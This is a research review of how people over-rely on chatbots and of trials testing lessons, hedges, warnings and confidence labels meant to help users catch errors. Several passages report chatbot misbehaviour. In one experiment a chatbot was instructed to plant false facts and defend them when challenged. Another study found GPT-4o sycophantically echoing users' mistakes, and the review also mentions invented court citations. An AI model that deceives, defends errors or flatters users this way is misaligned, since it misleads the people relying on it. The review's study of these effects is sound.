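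A survey is still a good way to learn what people worry about and want to know. In this one, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-play and games. The most common reason for checking, chosen by 58.5%, was to confirm the facts for themselves, and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important. But these are general reasons, and they don't show whether anyone checked a particular answer.

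### What people take "confidence" to mean

Before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 for an hour each, showing them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, which is the meaning closest to calibration. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

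The same confidence label could lead one user to skip a check and another to plan one. A 23-year-old woman thought high confidence meant the system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A 17-year-old said the label would help him decide how much research to do himself.

The interviewees had similar trouble with sources. The 17-year-old said a link made it seem as if the AI had done research to find the answer, yet he had followed links from chatbots to websites that didn't exist. The woman said she would click on a source, but probably not when she was in a rush. Some thought one credible source was enough, while others wanted ten. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each view is, and they were partly imagining what they would do. But their answers show that a developer can't assume everyone will read "85%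 confident" the same way.

### How trust changes after an error

People don't always lose trust in a chatbot after it misleads them. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Most (82%) knew that language models hallucinate, and 68% said it had happened to them. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

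Some of the large losses of trust happened during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one person wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. These answers show that an example can reduce someone's trust, but the survey didn't follow anyone to see whether the effect lasted or led to more checking.

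Someone who was already cautious can reasonably keep the same level of trust. One participant described "great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism" and said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". When the information had to be correct, their trust fell to 70% or 80%. Ryser and colleagues call this calibrated trust. It is a sensible rule for deciding when to check, but it isn't calibration in the sense of confidence that matches accuracy, because an answer doesn't become more reliable when less depends on it. To test for that kind of calibration, the researchers would have needed to know how often ChatGPT had been right.

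Participants who had encountered hallucinations mostly recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Those cues work for answers that are absurd or contradict themselves. One participant saw the limits of these cues, saying "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

### What people do when the answer is wrong

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed how people respond to wrong answers. The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-4 to give false information, then gave it to 77 people recruited from two universities. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot claimed, for instance,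 that matches were crucial on the moon, and that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates". If a participant objected, the chatbot defended the error.

For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of 11 or 20 planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they measured how much further people's answers were from the expert order with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, pause, copy and paste. A program then divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones, and the researchers looked for groups that correlated with high or low overreliance.

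| Behaviour | Heavier overreliance | Lighter overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Starting (article, trip) | No matching pattern | Scrolling and pausing on the task page in the first half minute |
| Referring back (ranking) | Returning to the chatbot for each item, with three or four switches in ten seconds | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking several items alone |
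| Editing (article) | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Placing the cursor at specific points and changing the wording |
| Doubting (ranking) | A long pause, then a follow-up question to the chatbot | No matching pattern |

Some of these links are nearly true by definition, because the researchers counted the errors left in the text, and anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Early reading is more informative because it came before the participants had much to copy. Several of the lighter users said they had formed a rough outline or an idea before turning to the chatbot. People who already have an answer in mind can compare the chatbot's answer with it, which may be why these users kept fewer errors, though they may also have been more diligent to begin with.

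The doubters suspected an error, but they put their questions to the chatbot that had made it. Some of the questions were sensible, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me". In a survey, these people could honestly have said that they question what they read. The pattern rests on only nine participants, and the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its answer, whereas an ordinary one might have admitted the mistake. Still, the lawyers in the Avianca case did much the same when they asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions it had invented.

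Users had a search engine available beside the chatbot throughout, but none of the five patterns consists of looking something up. Some users may still have searched, since the analysis included only behaviour that recurred and was associated with a consistent level of overreliance.

Overreliance also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait. Liu and colleagues quote the same participant as an example of heavy reliance on one task and light reliance on another. This person kept most of the chatbot's order when ranking items by their usefulness on the moon, but corrected the summary of an article "based on my own understanding". The article was on the screen to compare with the summary, while few people know what is useful on the moon.

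Logs like these are better evidence of checking than a survey, but they record what people did, not why. A pause could mean careful thought or distraction. Participants had 15 minutes per task, were told to use the chatbot, and were warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take the experiment seriously. Some of the hurried copying may therefore have been due to the time limit.

### Good advice that users did not pass on

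The planted errors were meant to catch people who trust too much, but people can also fail to use good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical cases, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

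When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the users' odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

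In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

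Users also left some of the models' suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Two users seem to have judged the advice by how human the chatbot appeared, and one of them noted that it "seemed pretty confident".

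More suspicion alone would not have helped these people, since many of them dropped a correct suggestion. They needed to give the model complete information and then find a way to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

Bean and colleagues assigned people at random, so the difference from the control group is good evidence of the effect of access to those chatbots. The trial doesn't show how often anybody doubted or checked an answer, so Blanchard and colleagues list it as a study of reliance only. The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but high scores on medical exams wouldn't prove that they do. When Bean's group replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

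### Explanations that raise confidence without accuracy

Medical students have more knowledge for judging an answer, but it may not protect them from being misled. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A third saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw plausible but misleading ones. Solan (2026) gives the results in *Study*, a news report on the trial.

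| AI explanation | Right answers | Average confidence (3-point scale) | Share of errors matching the option the misleading text promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation increased students' confidence by almost the same amount. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

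Correct explanations didn't help the students, which is odd, because they should have helped a great deal if students simply believed whatever they read. Students chose the option that the misleading text promoted about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% they got wrong), but chose the right option only 23% of the time when a correct explanation supported it. Perhaps the misleading texts pointed more plainly to one option. The questions were also very hard for these students, since guessing among five options would score 20%.

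Other evidence also finds harm from explanations, but it finds a benefit too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which AI explanations improved lay people's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice. According to DHInsights, a wrong answer without an explanation reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, so adding an explanation made the loss larger.

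*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the trial by Teng and colleagues with a study that had more encouraging results. In that study, 372 senior medical students used AI under supervision during a year of clinical work. Those who used it more reported greater AI literacy later, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Supervision may explain the contrast, as Ong and colleagues suggest, but the studies also used different measures. The 372 students rated their own critical thinking, while Teng's students had to answer questions. If Teng and colleagues had measured only the students' confidence, the misleading explanations would have seemed as helpful as the correct ones.

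## Trials of teaching users

The medical students tested by Teng and colleagues felt as sure of themselves after a misleading AI explanation as after a correct one. Teaching might help people like them, and the evidence so far suggests four things a course could cover:

- A fluent, confident answer may have nothing to support it.
- Some content fails more than the rest: rare facts, numbers, quotations and citations from chatbots, and words over silence from speech recognisers.
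- A better prompt gives the model complete information, mentions the cost of a mistake and leaves room for "I don't know".
- Checking means going to a source other than the model, such as a document, a database or the recording.

Few trials have taught any of this and then measured how people handled wrong answers. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate include only one with a course, which taught management consultants to write prompts. (Trials of a nudge for physicians and of ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes changed what people saw on the screen, not what they had learned.)

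Teaching also can't remove every cause of overreliance, since it doesn't give users more time to check output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that skilled professionals accept plausible errors partly because nobody has taught them where AI systems tend to fail, and partly because they lack the time to evaluate the output.

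### That fluent answers can be wrong

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). The short one introduced ChatGPT. The longer one, which took about four minutes to read, also explained next-token prediction, showed screenshots of hallucinations and gave tips for use. The 36 students in the analysis then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students could accept each solution, or reject it and choose from four other answers.

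| | Short text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

A trial of 36 students is too small to establish all that the title claims. Judging by the spread of their results, the longer text could have lowered the acceptance of wrong solutions by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. The rise in rejected right solutions, however, is statistically significant. The researchers also excluded five students who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This probably removed some of the least careful students from that group, which should have made the lesson look better.

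Students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times, because the puzzles were hard. When they rejected a right solution, they always got the puzzle wrong, since all the other choices were wrong. If both groups were equally good at solving the puzzles, students with the longer text would have got about 3.2 of the eight right and the others about 3.8. Taking more time wasn't a clear remedy, since slower students accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones.

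Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which short texts worked better. In one, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. In the other, a warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments.

Courses much longer than four minutes have not made people immune to models' errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional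 sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who had sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The two groups put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

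These averages understate the harm, because half the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice, but not whether it helped. Untrained physicians might also have got 62% of the cases with flawed advice right, or they might have got 40%. To find out, researchers would have to give the same advice to physicians who had not taken the course.

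Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that false information misleads people whatever its source, and that blanket skepticism is the wrong aim. Their objection to the term "automation bias" is fair, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The source may still make some difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), language models and people argued for assigned answers to reasoning questions. Participants followed the models 83% of the time and the people 65%, though the models may simply have argued better.

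*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence against blanket skepticism as an aim. It tested whether discrediting AI as a source beforehand would protect people from a misleading AI-generated article. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. The two experiments included 1,223 people, according to the study's preprint, so a tiny sample does not explain the result.

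The Royal Society, which published the study, reports that debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence. A correction identifies exactly which statement is false, but someone has to find it first, and a person alone with a chatbot usually has only a general suspicion that something may be false.

Urging people to be skeptical of AI may do harm. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Telling people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

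A more engaging lesson had better results, although on a different outcome. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game in which the player plays a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates example answers, and then picks the better of two acceptable replies. After each choice, the game updates a score and explains an idea, such as hallucination.

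The researchers randomly assigned American adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI, and analysed 274 of them. Immediately afterwards, each participant talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to extract money without giving a specific cause, or promoted certain hotels. Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

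Players gave in to the dubious request less often, but this may not reflect better judgement, since fewer of them donated to the charity as well. This resembles the school students' rejection of right answers. Among people who paid, players gave more than video watchers to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the dubious request ($43.18 against $60.82). That suggests players distinguished somewhat between the two, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused. No participant had to decide whether a factual claim was true, so the trial is only indirect evidence about confabulation. The game's effect didn't seem to come from distrust, since trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

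### Where models fail

Someone who knows a model's particular weaknesses can doubt some answers and accept the rest. For this to work, the errors have to follow a pattern that people can learn. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

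error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

High coverage means the pattern accounts for many of the model's mistakes. A high error ratio means users who avoid the model on questions that fit the pattern will lose few correct answers. "Hard questions" might have high coverage but a low error ratio, because the model also gets many hard questions right.

The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a collection of school maths problems, five types of problem met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type did, and it accounted for 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would still be exposed to almost nine in ten of the model's errors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if better models tend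 to make more scattered errors, there will be fewer such patterns to teach.

Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people, recruited from doctoral students and their friends, about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo. Before and after the lesson, participants looked at the same 20 exam questions on various subjects and said whether they would use the model for each. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where it would fail. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses to questions they didn't fit.

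The trial had no untaught group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time. In an earlier trial by Mozannar and colleagues, which used the same descriptions, teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly with the AI. The two results are compatible, because a person can know that the AI is probably wrong and still not know the answer.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a study in which 225 people spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. One group worked alone, a second saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and a third saw the same suggestions along with a note when the item was of a kind the AI often got wrong. In one such note, people read that the AI confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

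People given the notes were more accurate than people working alone when judging reviews and birds, but not satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without notes. The notes clearly helped people catch the AI's errors on only one of the six kinds of item that carried them, a pair of woodpeckers that people could tell apart well enough unaided. A note that the AI was unreliable on very short reviews was little use to people who couldn't recognise a fake review themselves. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the benefit when they credit the notes with better error checking and more appropriate reliance in all three tasks.

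Cabrera and colleagues displayed each note beside the item it concerned, so participants did not have to remember the weakness or work out when it applied. Some participants in the other study went wrong at those steps. The Cabrera experiment is therefore early evidence that specific information about failures can help, but weaker evidence that people can learn it in advance.

One trial taught people to be selective about which health questions they ask ChatGPT. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to a short animation, a set of images or a control group, and analysed 592 of them. On a five-point scale, the intention to ask a higher-risk question averaged about 3.1 in the control group, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after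 the animation. The intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. The general lessons had failed to produce this selectivity, but the trial measured only intentions, which are easier to change than habits.

None of these trials taught people to single out numbers, quotations or citations in an answer, although fake citations are among the errors most often recorded in court.

### How to prompt

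*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging classroom result. A two-hour workshop in a French middle school explained how language models generate text and why they go wrong. Working in small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

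Two days later, 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
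| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They did not become wary of everything, since the small difference between the groups on good prompts could easily be due to chance. When pupils in the comparison group replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers tended to get worse. Workshop pupils could rewrite a good prompt without making their answers worse.

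Class timetables rather than random assignment determined who attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The task was also easier in one respect than catching a confabulation. The chatbot's poor answers were mostly generic or incomplete because the prompt was vague. Pupils can notice a missing detail by rereading the question, but this won't reveal an invented detail in a complete answer.

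Pupils also rated their own understanding of AI and their own thinking habits. Neither rating predicted how well they did (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). A school that evaluated such a workshop only by questionnaire could easily misjudge it.

Users can also make an answer worse by putting their own mistakes into the prompt. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied this in 60 adults with little chatbot experience. Each person ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. On average, a first ranking contained 2.2 items that experts had not chosen. For each additional such item in a person's first ranking, GPT-4o's own recommendation contained about 0.26 more of them. The more of a person's errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse that person's final ranking tended to be.

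After two such tasks, everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users. Then 32 people learned prompting strategies aimed at sycophancy: leaving out their own assumptions, asking for criticism and asking for evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts. Both groups then did two more tasks.

The specific training made GPT-4o much less likely to put a user's wrong item at the same rank as the user had. The change in the odds was about a quarter of the change in the other group. But GPT-4o still repeated just as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate, so the change was not much of an improvement. The group with specific training also started with more closely matched rankings, so part of the change may be a return to a more typical level.

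Liu and colleagues found that people who began with their own idea of an answer accepted fewer of a chatbot's errors. A user can form an answer first and still follow the advice to leave assumptions out of the prompt by not mentioning that answer until the chatbot has replied.

### How to check

These trials provide the least evidence about checking, the skill most directly related to confabulation. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left verification with outside sources out of their workshop. The training by Koyuturk and colleagues included asking the chatbot for evidence, but a model can confabulate evidence too. The physicians' course covered critical evaluation, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course led them to check more.

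People's final answers alone can't show whether a lesson in checking worked. In the maths trial, for example, a student who noticed ChatGPT's mistake but could not solve the puzzle got the same mark as one who believed the wrong answer.

No trial seems to have taught people to check automatic transcripts, though one may have been missed, since Blanchard and colleagues' review covers only chatbots. Users could be taught to look for repeated phrases and video sign-offs, replay the audio around long pauses, and confirm every drug name and every "no" in a medical note. The trial would need to use mostly correct transcripts. If half the practice sentences contained invented text, people might learn to change things freely, and could then introduce more errors than they removed in transcripts where only one sentence in a hundred contains any. The training would be useless with a product that deletes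 the recording.

### Length, practice and delay

The trials differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what makes a lesson work. The table leaves out the physicians' trial, which did not compare participants by training, and trials that measured only belief or intention.

| Trial | Lesson | When tested | Handling of poor output or requests | Handling of good output or requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
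| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute general text | Same session | No clear change | Rejected more of it |
| Fan and colleagues | Game about how models learn | Same session | Gave in less often | Also gave less often to a charity |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Videos, with specific prompting advice | Same session | Fewer errors echoed at the same rank, but no better final answers | Not measured separately |
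| Stringham and colleagues | Descriptions of one model's weaknesses | Same session | Better at predicting failures, worse in some subjects | Not measured separately |
| Cabrera and colleagues | Notes about specific weaknesses | Note shown beside the item | Clear help with one kind of item in six | No loss |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop on models and prompts | Two days later | Accepted fewer poor prompts, asked more follow-up questions | No clear loss |

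Specific lessons seem to work better than general ones, mainly because they discourage users less from relying on good output. Practice may also help. Pupils in the workshop and players of the game made choices and saw the consequences, whereas students given the four-minute text only read it. But the workshop was longer than most of the other lessons, and its trial assigned whole classes, so something other than practice could explain its advantage.

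Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback without any teaching. In one of their experiments, students discussed four reasoning questions with a language model that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students were told the correct answer after each question. On a fifth question, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

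| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not distinguish a reliable model from one that had misled them four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Feedback taught them to resist the misleading model, but also to trust the reliable one, which then persuaded two thirds of them to abandon a correct answer.

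Most users of current chatbots are closer to that last group, because the model is usually right. Practice with feedback can teach them how reliable it is on average, but to catch its errors they need something else, such as knowledge of the subject or a source to check. They also get much less feedback in ordinary use than the experiment provided, because nobody marks the answers.

The longest delay in these comparisons was two days, so they can't show whether a lesson lasts for a school year or a career. Lessons about specific failures may also go out of date even if people remember them. Stringham and colleagues taught the weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo. A user who still avoided chatbots for elementary maths because of that lesson would now be rejecting mostly correct answers.

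## Trials of warnings, confidence signals, highlighting and source links

Because Cabrera and colleagues placed notes beside each item, people did not need to remember a lesson. An interface can remove that need for any user, trained or not. Researchers have tested cautions ranging from a fixed notice on every answer to a coloured mark on one sentence.

A caution can help people tell good answers from bad ones only if it appears more often on the bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gets a share r of yes-or-no questions right. A user who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones follows a share f of them and gives the opposite answer to the rest. The share of questions the user gets right is

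rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)

Several of the main experiments use a chatbot that is wrong on half the questions, because researchers need enough errors to study. This design hides most of the accuracy users would lose by distrusting everything. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user follows 80% of its answers, the user gets 74% right. If a notice makes the same user follow only 60%, that falls to 58%. But if the chatbot is right only half the time, the user gets 50% right whatever share they follow.

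### The same notice on every answer

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the kind of notice that chatbot users see most often. They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to diagnose three written cases, choosing between two diagnoses for each. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answers. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

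The title overstates these results. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut changes of mind from 15.3% to about 8% or raised them to about 32%. The students also took little advice to begin with, which left little reliance for the warning to reduce. In earlier experiments on advice of all kinds, people moved on average 30% of the way towards the adviser's answer, twice as far as these students did.

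A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was never plainly wrong, and a student who ignored it had not caught an error. The trial is fair evidence that the notice doesn't much change how often sceptical students take debatable advice, but it can't show whether the notice helps anyone reject a confabulation.

A disclaimer did somewhat better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus. Asking twice makes it possible to distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already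 agreed with it, which a study that collects only final answers can't do.

One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a standing disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out from the reasoning. These changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, so they also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT. That part of the experiment had just two questions, so the result needs repeating with more.

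Leaving out the answer made people better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but they also took significantly more time. Bo and colleagues also found that in some conditions people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, which gave them no reason to go back and check.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues researchers have tried. These warnings are also among the easiest cues for an organisation to add, which probably explains why they are so common.

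### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can hedge some answers and state others plainly, and the wording makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer introduced by various phrases. They did so for 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". (Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise.)

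Hedging had a much smaller effect when people saw full answers with links and could search the web. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that a search engine could not immediately answer. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers, four right and four wrong, based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot. The first of these groups saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

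People got 63.9% of the questions right when the AI's answers were unhedged, 67.9% when its hedges were impersonal and 72.8% when they were in the first person. Only the first-person improvement was statistically significant. People without AI got 74.2% right. The table separates the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong. Its figures are estimates from an exploratory analysis, so small differences between rows mean little.

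| Group and type of answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |

The group without AI did best because the AI was so often wrong. According to the first two rows, an AI that never hedged raised accuracy by 10.6 points where it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points where it was wrong. At those rates, it would help overall only if it got at least three quarters of such questions right. Part of the loss came from people searching less. They reported using their own internet search for 93% of questions without AI and 19% with the unhedged AI.

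The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedges still helped, probably because they prompted people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also did better on unhedged wrong answers than the group that never saw a hedge (43.6% against 33.0%), so seeing some hedges may have made them warier of the whole system.

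The last four rows also give a rough idea of when a hedge is worthwhile. A first-person hedge gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones. If w is the chance that the answer is wrong, the hedge changes accuracy by

8.4w − 3.0(1 − w)

points, which is positive when w is above about 26%. For the impersonal wording, the same sum gives about 43%. A chatbot that put a first-person hedge on answers with only a 10% chance of being wrong would lower its users' accuracy by about two points. So hedges should be fairly rare, and they should appear on the right answers, which depends on how well the chatbot can estimate its own chance of being wrong.

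People also said they would want to use a system that hedged in the first person less than one that never hedged (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5). One participant complained that the hedging system was "very non-committal". This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the wording that best protected users from errors.

In a real product, the hedges would follow the model's own confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which explanations that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Narrowing that gap is a better aim than making people less confident in general. But hedging by the model's confidence doesn't help with errors the model makes with full confidence, and there were many of those in the tests of detectors.

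### Labels and percentages

A separate label can show confidence without changing the wording of the answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

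Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or source icons with a sentence on how much the sources agreed. The researchers varied confidence independently of correctness, so either rating could appear with a right or wrong answer.

| | Average rating of accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
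| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer right | 3.77 |
| Answer wrong | 3.62 |

The confidence rating the researchers assigned to an answer affected people's judgement of it about as much as whether the answer was true, and both effects were small. Even people who saw a low-confidence signal rated the answer closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate".

The type of indicator also mattered little. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage. Several of the eight young people Warren's group had interviewed preferred percentages for their exactness, so the indicator people ask for may not be the one they find most convincing. After the researchers revealed the correct answer, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but whether the chatbot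 had been right had an enormous effect.

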